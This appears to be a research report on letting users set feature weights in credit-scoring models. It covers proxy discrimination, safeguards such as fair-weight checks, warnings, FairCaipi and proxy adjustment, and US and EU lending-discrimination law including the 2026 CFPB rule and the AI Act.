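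The researchers also asked people to rate each input on eight properties, such as its relevance, its reliability and whether a person can choose it. Three of the properties relate to past disadvantage: whether membership of a protected group can cause the input, whether using it can harm such a group, and whether using it can create a vicious cycle. A single logistic model used the eight ratings to predict, with 88 per cent accuracy, whether an online worker would call an input fair. The vicious cycle rating was a statistically significant predictor, but the two ratings about protected groups were not.

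People disagreed most about those two properties. One model could predict most people's judgments, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that respondents reason similarly about fairness but disagree about the facts, such as whether group membership causes a feature.

That applies to only part of the dispute over income and employment. Sometimes people object that a feature misrepresents a person's risk, as with the arrest records. If hiring discrimination has kept reliable people in short jobs, employment length understates their ability to repay. Repayment data can show whether it does, and if so, a supporter of affordability should want the model corrected. The correction may require training with the protected attribute, so that the model can weight employment length differently for each group.

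At other times, the feature is accurate. A person whom employers have underpaid for years may be unable to afford the loan. Better data won't settle that case, because the disagreement is about whether the lender should help make up for an injustice it didn't cause. Approving a loan the applicant can't repay is a poor remedy, so the strongest case for a lower income weight probably concerns people close to the cut-off.

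### Why users notice protected attributes more easily than proxies

Users can object to a feature only if they notice what it does. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 350 people in the United States. Each person saw 20 loan applications with a model's predictions and judged whether each borrower would repay on time. The loans came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender and university. They linked being a woman to late repayment, so the models learned a bias against women.

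Some participants saw the applicant's gender. Others instead saw the applicant's university, a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Of the 350 participants, 206 also saw a chart explaining how much each feature had pushed the prediction up or down. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had predicted on-time repayment for 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were linked to women.

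The table shows the estimated effects. Participants rated the model's fairness on a five-point scale. The last column shows the change in the ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's, which equals the DPR when women have the lower rate. "Unclear" means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Feature shown and change made | Fairness rating | Women's acceptance rate | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
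|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: explanation added | −0.89 | −13 points | −0.13 |
| University: explanation added | Unclear | −7 points | −0.10 |
| Gender, with explanation: bias disclosed | Unclear | +8 points | Unclear |
| University, with explanation: bias disclosed | −0.43 | +7 points | +0.10 |
| University, with explanation: bias and link to gender disclosed | −0.66 | +10 points | +0.16 |

The explanations helped people recognise the bias when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women. Some of them adopted the model's bias against women's colleges, writing that an applicant from one "didn't go to a good college". People who saw no explanations relied more on their own impressions of a university.

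The disclosures reversed much of this effect but did little more. People who saw both explanations and disclosures were more aware of the bias than people who saw neither, but the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates was not clearly different between the two groups. Disclosures alone didn't clearly change the ratio either.

The participants judged applications and couldn't change the model, so the experiment doesn't show which weights they would have chosen. But their charts contained much the same information as the coloured bars in Nakao and colleagues' interface, so users of such an interface will probably object to gender more readily than to a proxy that looks like a sign of merit.

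Employment length may be even harder to recognise as a proxy for gender than attendance at a women's college. Some participants had trouble remembering which colleges were women's colleges, but a list can identify them. Men and women both have short and long employment and differ only in how often they have each, so a given number of years in a job doesn't identify someone's gender.

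## Which safeguards keep user-set weights from widening group gaps?

Users often don't recognise that an input such as employment length is a proxy for a protected attribute, so software that lets them change weights needs another way to detect how the changes affect groups. Researchers have proposed checking the weights, warning the user, retraining on corrected examples, altering the proxy itself and filtering the feedback. Their tests were small or simulated, and none took place in a live lending system.

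### Checking the weights and suggesting the nearest ones that pass

Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2017), in *Designing Fair Ranking Schemes*, built a system that checks a user's proposed weights for a linear score. The system ranks everyone with those weights and tests whether the ranking meets a fairness criterion. If the ranking fails, the system returns the closest weights that pass. In their main example, a college gives school grades and a test score equal weight and admits the top 500 applicants. It wants at least 200 women among them but gets 150, so the system suggests weights of 0.55 for grades and 0.45 for the test.

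Infinitely many weights are possible, but the ranking changes only at weights that give two applicants the same score. In an invented example, a lender scores four applicants on income and employment length, accepts two, and wants at least one of those two to be a foreign national.

| Applicant | Income | Employment length |
|---|---|---|
| A, citizen | 7 | 5 |
| B, citizen | 6 | 6 |
| C, foreign national | 9 | 1 |
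| D, foreign national | 1 | 9 |

If income has a share *p* of the total weight, A scores 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*) and C scores 9*p* + (1 − *p*). They tie at *p* = 2/3, and C ranks above A at higher shares and below A at lower ones. The four applicants form six pairs, which tie at five different shares (37.5, 40, 50, 62.5 and 66.7 per cent). The ranking can't change between neighbouring ties, so one test in each interval covers every setting in it.

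| Income's share of the weight | Accepted | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | B and D | Yes |
| 40% to 62.5% | A and B | No |
| Above 62.5% | A and C | Yes |

Asudeh and colleagues represent the two weights as an arrow on a graph, with one weight on each axis. Doubling both weights lengthens the arrow but doesn't change the ranking, so only the arrow's angle matters, and each tie between two items occurs at a single angle. Their software sorts these angles and goes through them from one axis to the other. At each angle, it swaps the tied pair in the ranking and repeats the fairness check. It stores the angles where the ranges that pass the check begin and end.

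After this preparation, the system only has to look up the user's angle. In the example, equal weights are at 45 degrees, which fails. The nearest passing ranges start at 56 degrees (40 per cent income) and 31 degrees (62.5 per cent income), so the system suggests 40 per cent, the closer of the two. In the researchers' tests with two features, a lookup took 30 microseconds on average, while just sorting the people by score took 25 milliseconds.

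Researchers tried 100 random sets of weights for three features on COMPAS data about 6,889 criminal defendants. A set passed if at most 60 per cent of the top-ranked 30 per cent of defendants were African American. Fifty-two sets passed, and the researchers' system found a passing alternative for each of the other 48. The angle between the original weights and the alternative was at most 34 degrees in all 48 cases and at most 23 degrees in 38 of them. The researchers call these alternatives close, which is generous, because a turn of 34 degrees from two equal weights makes one more than five times the other.

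How far a user's weights are from weights that pass the fairness limit depends on how strongly the features reveal the group. When the researchers ranked people by youth and juvenile offences and limited the share of people aged 35 or under, weights passed only if age counted less than a third as much as offences. A user who wanted age to count most would get back nearly the opposite. When the limit was based on race instead, passing weights were never more than about 6 degrees from the user's.

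Users can also limit how far the system may move their weights. *Finding a Fair Scoring Function for Top-k Selection* (2025) gives the example of an admissions officer who wants roughly equal weights and allows each to vary between 0.45 and 0.55. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) adds a second protected attribute to this example. Weights of 0.54 and 0.46 satisfy the rule for gender, but the officer has to accept 0.6 and 0.4 to satisfy it for race as well.

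The exact method becomes impractical with many features because the computation it needs grows exponentially with their number. Asudeh and colleagues therefore offer an approximate version, which they timed with up to six features. The loan model that Nakao and colleagues used had 26. *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* (2019) instead proposes trying random weights, which takes less computation but can miss small ranges of fair weights. If a range covers one ten-thousandth of all possible weights, 1,000 random tries have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If they all miss, the software could wrongly report that no fair weights exist.

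The nearest passing weights are also fragile because they lie on the edge of a passing range. At exactly 40 per cent in the example, A and D tie for second place, so the same weights could fail with a slightly different set of applicants. A lender could require weights some distance inside the range, but would still have to repeat the check on new applicants.

The check also doesn't measure repayment. It compares group shares among the people at the top of the ranking, so a set of weights can meet the target while choosing riskier applicants within each group, as Lipton and colleagues warned. A lender would need a second check on expected defaults. The method does avoid one mistake that a fixed cut-off can cause, because it holds the number of people accepted constant when comparing weights.

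### Warnings and charts

Warnings are much easier to build, and they leave the decision to the user. In the mortgage experiment by Li and Toxtli-Hernández, participants saw a warning under the list of features that the selected fields "can potentially introduce bias into the model", but they could continue without responding to it.

People who got this notice and the chart of true positive rates used about half as many sensitive features as the others, and their models' EOD was about a third as large. Several wrote that the warning had influenced their choice of features. Unsurprisingly, accuracy remained their main concern, since their task was to build the best-performing model.

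The safeguard did not clearly reduce usability. Participants rated the software at 68.0 out of 100 with the notice and chart and 72.1 without them (p = 0.27). With the safeguard, they also rated their own models slightly less acceptable for real loan decisions, at 3.05 compared with 3.60 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.09). Li and Toxtli-Hernández suggest that seeing the gaps made people more cautious. That is plausible, but 34 participants are too few to distinguish the difference in acceptability from chance or to rule out a moderate loss of usability. The researchers recruited 48 people but excluded 14 who failed attention checks or didn't follow the instructions.

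Every participant in the treatment group got both the notice and the chart, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. The notice is triggered only by the names of protected attributes, so someone who drops gender and relies heavily on a proxy for it never sees a warning. It also gives the same advice whether the attribute carries a penalty or a bonus. In the Home Credit simulations by Kelley and colleagues, a lender who followed that advice by deleting gender would have made the outcome worse for women.

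A chart shows how the model's decisions affect each group, including through proxies. But users have to act on it correctly, and in the second study by Taka and colleagues, people who saw fairness figures after every change still produced a less fair pooled model. Showing the acceptance rate and expected defaults beside the chart would also show when a model had closed the gap by accepting almost everyone.

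### Correcting explanations

*FairCaipi* (Heidrich, Slany and colleagues, 2023) lets users object to the reason for a decision and changes the training data in response. The software picks the loan application closest to the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and asks the user for the correct outcome. If the model was wrong, the software adds the corrected case to the training data. Otherwise, it shows the user how much each feature contributed and asks whether the explanation is biased.

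The researchers call an explanation biased if being a woman was a reason for a rejection or being a man was a reason for an acceptance. The software then adds a copy of the application with the same outcome and the opposite gender, and retrains the model.

Suppose 10 men and 10 women have identical finances, and 6 of the men and 4 of the women repaid their loans. A model with gender as an input predicts a 60 per cent chance of repayment for the men and 40 per cent for the women. If the software copies each case and switches the gender in the copy, the data contain 20 men and 20 women, and 10 in each group repaid. A model trained on the enlarged data predicts 50 per cent for everyone.

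A model without gender would make the same prediction, because 10 of the original 20 people repaid. Copying every case therefore has the same effect as deleting gender and retraining, and the model shifts weight to the proxies in the same way. FairCaipi copies only the cases that users mark, which are rejected women and accepted men. If it copied the 6 women who defaulted and the 6 men who repaid all at once, the predictions would reverse to 62.5 per cent for women and 37.5 per cent for men. Retraining after each case should prevent this, provided users stop marking explanations once gender no longer matters.

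Heidrich and colleagues tested the method on the German credit data with a simulated user, a program that had the true outcomes and applied their definition of bias. As published, the definition uses the size of gender's contribution but not its direction, so the program could also label a woman's rejection as biased when her gender had counted in her favour. The model started with 550 loans, drew on another 150 and was tested on 300. In 100 rounds, the program corrected about 35 outcomes and 30 explanations.

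The table compares the result with the original model and with Reweighing, an established method that gives training cases different weights to balance outcomes between groups. All the gaps disadvantage women.

| Measure | Original | FairCaipi | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in acceptance rates | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| EOD | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.124 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.262 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
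| AOD | 0.157 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

FairCaipi reduced every gap without reducing accuracy. But a test set of 300 loans from these data has only about 93 women, about 33 of them bad risks. Accepting four more of those 33 would narrow the gap in false positive rates by 0.12. The corrected outcomes also gave the model new information, which may explain part of the improvement. The sex field in these data also groups single men with women.

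The zero for Reweighing is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If a model accepts a smaller share of women than men among both good and bad risks, its overall acceptance rates can be equal only if a much larger share of women than men are good risks, but in the full data set that share is smaller for women. The zero may describe the reweighted training data instead of the model's decisions.

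Heidrich and colleagues don't expect the method to fix bias that works through proxies. If a model marks women down for short employment, the explanation lists employment length, so a user looking for gender finds nothing to correct. Their design shows fairness measures before and after each correction and notifies users whose corrections, or failure to correct, made the measures worse. This could catch some mistakes, but the researchers haven't tested it with people.

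### Changing the feature instead of its weight

As a compromise between keeping a proxy and deleting it, Sharma proposes changing the feature's values so that they reveal less about the group. A simple way to do this is to cap them. Length of credit history helps predict default but also reveals age, since no 25-year-old has a 30-year history. If a lender records every history above 10 years as 10, the feature no longer singles out the oldest applicants but still separates short histories from longer ones.

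Sharma's adjuster instead adds a correction calculated from each person's other features. Training minimises *M*² + λ × (average squared correction). *M* is a smoothed version of the protected group's largest share in any range of the adjusted feature. Sharma's proxy test uses the same quantity without smoothing. A smaller λ allows larger corrections.

Sharma first tested this on simulated data, with a threshold of 83 per cent for the group's largest share. The three strongest proxies started between 83 and 95 per cent, and the adjusters reduced them to between 24 and 45 per cent. When the proxy was a good predictor of the outcome, the adjusted version kept 68 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. When it was a weak predictor, the adjusted version kept 39 to 137 per cent, a range that mostly reflects noise because deletion would have lost so little accuracy.

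The Californian census data show how λ controls the compromise. In these results, education is the proxy, the group makes up about 12 per cent of the population, and a neural network is the adjuster.

| Version of education | Group's largest share in any range | Accuracy gain over deletion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 100% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24% | 89% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16% | 77% |
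| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14% | 51% |
| Deleted | 11% | 0% |

These figures describe one feature, but the lending model also uses the others. Because the correction depends only on those other features, a flexible model can in principle calculate and undo it. Retraining an ordinary linear model undoes a linear correction exactly, so every prediction and group gap stays the same as with the original feature. Sharma's models weren't linear, and a complicated correction is harder to undo, but the combined features still contain most or all of the original information.

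The adjuster could help more when a user changes a weight by hand and nobody retrains the model. Suppose one group is 1 unit behind on employment length on average, and the adjuster reduces this difference to 0.2. Raising the weight by 0.5 then adds 0.1 to the gap in average scores instead of 0.5. The lender would have to check that the average difference shrinks, because Sharma's training targets the most revealing range, not the average.

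Users might also object to the slider, because someone who raises the weight of "education" is now partly raising the weight of a correction they can't see.

### Screening and pooling feedback

A lender can also let people set any weights they like, then filter the results before they reach the live model. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) offers a way to do this, though with simulated weights. Its method draws many sets of weights, ranks the candidates under each set, and records how often each candidate gets each rank. Each ranking gets a fairness weight between 0 and 1, so unfair rankings count for less in the totals.

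For the four loan applicants above, suppose income's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. The simplest filter gives passing rankings a weight of 1 and failing ones a weight of 0.

| Applicant | Accepted, all rankings | Accepted, passing rankings only |
|---|---|---|
| A, citizen | 60% | 48% |
| B, citizen | 62.5% | 52% |
| C, foreign national | 37.5% | 48% |
| D, foreign national | 40% | 52% |

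If the lender accepts the two applicants with the highest percentages, it accepts A and B under the unfiltered totals and B and D under the filtered totals. Accepting B and D meets the fairness rule.

Averaging the weights themselves is riskier. One user might give income 30 per cent of the weight and another 70 per cent. Both settings could pass the fairness test while their average, 50 per cent, fails it. The lender therefore has to test the pooled model as well as each user's settings.

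No published study appears to have screened real users' weights in this way. In the experiment by Nakao and colleagues, a filter that kept only the people whose weights raised the DPR would have kept 115 of 230, but some may have raised it by luck. If nobody's changes had any real effect and chance alone spread the measured DPRs around 0.718 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the better half would still average about 0.76. That apparent improvement would disappear with new applicants. The lender should therefore select users' weights on one set of applications and test the result on another.

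Filtering also overrides people who gave feedback in good faith. Someone who raises the weight of income because they care about affordability may have their feedback discarded under a fairness rule they never agreed to. A lender that invites feedback should at least tell people about the filter.

### Testing when group membership is only an estimate

A notice about sensitive features needs only a list of their names. The other safeguards compare groups, so they need data on each person's group. The lender can usually keep this data from the model that makes decisions. In the system by Asudeh and colleagues, the score uses ordinary features, and only the fairness check uses the protected attribute. Sharma's adjuster needs the attribute only during training, as does the method that trains a model with the attribute and then averages it out. FairCaipi is an exception, because the attribute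 must remain a model input for users to see it in the explanations.

Lenders that don't hold these data often estimate them from names and addresses. Generali Lince and colleagues prove with two counterexamples that a model can be perfectly fair to the estimated groups but unfair to the real ones. They describe this result as folklore and say they could find no precise reference for it. The table shows their first counterexample as counts for 100 citizens and 100 foreign nationals. The estimate classifies all the foreign nationals correctly but misclassifies 20 citizens as foreign.

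| | Citizens accepted | Foreign nationals accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated to be citizens | 40 of 80 | None in this group | 50% |
| Estimated to be foreign nationals | 20 of 20 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| Everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |

The two estimated groups have the same acceptance rate, so the measured demographic parity ratio (DPR) is 1. The real rates are 60 per cent for citizens and 40 per cent for foreign nationals, so the real DPR is 0.67. The 20 citizens misclassified as foreign nationals all got loans, which raised that group's estimated acceptance rate and hid the gap.

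In the second counterexample, the correction works perfectly with the true groups, putting 50 per cent of each in the top half of the intended score range. If the lender applies it using estimated group membership, the figures are 25 per cent for one group and 50 per cent for the other.

Errors distort the measured gap less if they are unrelated to the decision. If the estimate misclassifies a random 10 per cent of each group, the measured acceptance rates are 58 and 42 per cent, and the DPR is 0.72 instead of 0.67. A lender that knows the error rates can correct for this, as Sharma does in the proxy test.

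In lending, however, the addresses used to estimate race are also related to income, so the people whom the estimate misclassifies may well differ from the rest of their group in ways that affect the decision. Asking a random sample of applicants for their actual group membership would avoid this problem. With 500 people in each group and acceptance rates of 60 and 40 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the DPR runs from about 0.59 to 0.76, which is narrow enough to show that the DPR is below 0.8.

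## What does the law say about deleting protected attributes and reweighting proxies?

US federal law generally requires lenders to keep race and sex out of a credit model, even if including them would help the disadvantaged group. A lender may also be liable for unequal acceptance rates, depending on the type of loan, the state and a 2026 federal rule that opponents are challenging in court. EU law restricts the inputs and also applies to the results.

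### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute, or a stand-in for it, to make a decision about someone, even without a hostile motive. A bank that adds points to every woman's score because women repay more reliably is still treating men and women differently.

Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than others, without a good enough reason. The doctrine comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company hadn't shown that they predicted job performance.

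Congress later wrote the test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. A worker first has to identify a practice that causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the worker can win by pointing to an alternative that causes a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

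The two doctrines can conflict. Deleting gender satisfies the disparate treatment doctrine, but it lowered women's approval rate on the platform that Coots and colleagues studied. That result would count against the lender under a disparate impact test, but the lender still couldn't put gender back into the model.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans disparate treatment in lending based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or income from public assistance. Many lay users in the experiments by Taka and colleagues raised the weight of marital status, which a US lender could not lawfully do.

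ECOA makes a partial exception for age. Lenders may use it in a scoring system that is empirically derived and statistically sound, as long as the system doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. A weight that a user picks by hand doesn't come from repayment data, so it would probably fall outside the exception. Nationality is also less clear-cut, because lenders may consider immigration status where it affects their ability to recover a debt.

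### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, 2025). It directs agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review pending ones, including those under ECOA. An executive order can't repeal a statute, however, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

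The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then changed Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Under the old official commentary, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means couldn't reasonably meet equally well. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deletes this test and states that ECOA does not provide for it. The change takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

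Proxies remain unlawful if the lender designs or applies them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. Under the new rule, a lender may weight employment length heavily because it predicts repayment, even if fewer women get loans as a result, but may not do so in order to exclude women.

The CFPB's main argument rests on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has found impact liability in statutes whose text refers to effects, such as Title VII's phrase "otherwise adversely affect", but ECOA only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. Opponents reply that the Court has also accepted impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that contains no such phrase, and they cite a Senate report on the 1976 amendments to ECOA, which said that courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB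 answers that other provisions of the Fair Housing Act pointed to effects and that a committee report can't override the text.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have accepted such claims, with little analysis, and two that have assumed without deciding that ECOA allows them. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the two decisions accepting them, on other grounds.

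Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule. Fair housing groups filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, as Casey (2026) reported in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

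The new rule also leaves open whether lenders can still use estimates of applicants' race or sex to check their own decisions. Many lenders make such estimates because Regulation B generally stops them from asking for this information, except for purposes such as mortgage reporting and self-testing. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that these checks were still allowed, but it declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

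### Where an impact test still applies

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. A bank that gives employment the same weight in its home-loan and car-loan models could therefore face a federal disparate-impact claim over the home loans but not the car loans.

State law may cover the car loans too. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association says that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

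Massachusetts has applied an impact test to an automated loan model. In July 2025, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, whose model had used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. The state alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Since January 2026, Illinois has similarly prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as proxies for protected groups.

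Some of these state laws may not survive, because Executive Order 14281 directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, and to act if it does.

### The legal force of the 0.8 rule

The 0.8 threshold for the DPR comes from hiring. A panel advising California's fair employment commission proposed it in 1971, and federal agencies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate for any group below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

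A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove discrimination, since the employer can still justify the practice. Under the guidelines, smaller differences, with ratios above 0.8, can also count against the employer if they are statistically and practically significant. Suppose a lender accepts 60 per cent of 10,000 men and 54 per cent of 10,000 women. The DPR is 0.90, but a gap that large would almost never arise by chance in samples of this size. If another lender accepts 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the DPR is only 0.75, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

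The rule has no special status in lending. Lenders calculate the same ratio to look for disparate impact, as Sharma describes, but ECOA sets no threshold. Decisions made with the pooled weights in the experiment by Nakao and colleagues met the rule's threshold, but that does not establish that they were lawful.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Where an impact test applies, a lender's defence can fail if another model would serve the business as well with a smaller gap. Lenders that want to avoid this search for such a model themselves. They drop or reweight features, retrain, and compare the candidates on accuracy and group gaps. Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and makes 1,000 loans under each of three invented models:

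| Model | Men accepted | Women accepted | DPR | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 580 | 420 | 0.72 | 50 |
| Telephone field deleted | 570 | 430 | 0.75 | 50 |
| Income weight reduced | 545 | 455 | 0.83 | 58 |

Deleting the telephone field narrows the gap at no cost, so the lender would struggle to defend keeping the field. Reducing the weight of income narrows the gap much more but causes eight extra defaults. If each default costs the lender 5,000 dollars, the change costs 40 dollars per loan.

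Whether the lender must accept that loss is disputed. Sharma cites the argument that a lender can reject an alternative that fails its "business objective", however the lender defines it. A lender that defines the objective as the highest possible accuracy could reject almost any alternative. Many more alternatives qualify if the lender only has to show that its loans remain profitable.

Weights from lay users could supply candidates for this search. They could also become evidence against a lender that collected them, found that they narrowed a gap without making the model perform worse, and kept its old model. But a candidate must be a rule the lender could apply to everyone, so weights set separately for each application don't qualify.

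### Can choosing weights to close a gap be disparate treatment?

In the example, the lender compared the models partly by how many women each accepted, so sex influenced the choice of model even though the final model doesn't use it. The CFPB worries that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race or sex, which it regards as a constitutional problem. Its new commentary covers proxies meant to advantage a group as well as those meant to harm one. A lender that raises the weight of employment length to approve more women might therefore break the rule against disparate treatment.

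Defenders of the search answer that the same scoring formula applies to everyone, and that replacing an unnecessary barrier gives nobody a preference. Opponents of the rule change also told the CFPB that the agency had given no example of a lender using protected characteristics to avoid liability.

The closest Supreme Court decision is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because very few Black and Hispanic candidates had scored high enough. The Court called this disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the Court also said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before giving it. By analogy, comparing weights before a model goes live is safer than changing them after seeing who got a loan. Lower courts have not yet settled how far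 the analogy applies to lending.

Kleinberg and colleagues and Lipton and colleagues favour separate cut-offs for each group, which means using group membership in every decision. Title VII explicitly forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, and in lending they would normally be disparate treatment. Asudeh and colleagues' system keeps the group out of the score but adjusts the weights until a set number of women qualify, which resembles a quota. Training with a protected attribute and then averaging it out gives everyone the same formula and sets no target, so it's easier to defend than either, but its legality is also untested.

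Special purpose credit programs once gave lenders a clearer legal route for aiming credit at a particular group. The 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for these programs.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than someone else in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means that a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination generally cannot be justified this way. EU law sets no fixed threshold, such as 0.8, for how large a group's disadvantage must be.

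Finland's discrimination tribunal applied the ban to a credit model in 2018. The lender Svea Ekonomi had scored applicants partly by sex, native language, age and place of residence. It refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man who would have got it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found discrimination and prohibited the practice.

Using a proxy can also be direct discrimination. In the 2015 *CHEZ* case, an electricity company had placed meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and that a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma could also claim discrimination. Weerts and colleagues argue that a model discriminates directly when it uses a feature inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. Income and employment length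 are rarely linked that closely, so they usually raise questions of indirect discrimination.

Protected characteristics vary by sector. EU directives have long covered sex and ethnic origin in services such as loans, but the general rules on age, religion and disability apply to employment. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, fills much of this gap for consumer loans. It bars discrimination based on nationality, place of residence or any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but allows different terms where objective criteria justify them.

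### Using sensitive data to find bias

EU data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so a lender can use them to test for gaps between groups under the ordinary data rules.

For the special categories, Article 10(5) of the AI Act creates a limited permission. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for credit scoring and hiring, may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2024 text sets these conditions:

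- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- The provider limits reuse, applies strong security such as pseudonymisation, and controls and documents access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

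The deletion condition is awkward to apply when users can adjust the weights. Each new set of weights can create a new gap between groups, so the provider might need the deleted data again.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them and extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal that would start the rules on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The deal kept the strict necessity standard.

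### Who answers for weights that users set?

In the United States, ECOA applies to creditors, including anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions. A lender that adopts weights suggested by a lay user in a study is a creditor, but the user is not. The lender still has to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision.

Customers' preferences are unlikely to excuse discrimination. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), a federal appeals court held that passengers' preference for women didn't justify an airline's refusal to hire men as cabin crew. Software suppliers may share responsibility. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination case to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent.

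Intent is harder to assign when users choose the weights. Suppose a few users lower the weight of a feature because they want fewer foreigners to get loans, and the lender averages their weights with everyone else's without knowing their motive. Under the CFPB's new wording, a claimant would have to show that someone designed or applied the proxy with discriminatory intent. No court appears to have decided whether a user's intent counts as the lender's. The lender's position is much weaker if it learns of the motive and keeps the weights.

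In the EU, the lender is responsible for discrimination in the loans it offers, and the AI Act adds duties for the system's provider and for the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. A bank that buys a scoring system can take on the provider's duties by modifying it substantially. A substantial modification is generally a change that the original compliance assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A slider whose full range the provider tested in advance would probably not count, but letting users add or delete features might. A consumer who moves the slider for a personal loan application has none of these duties, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer.
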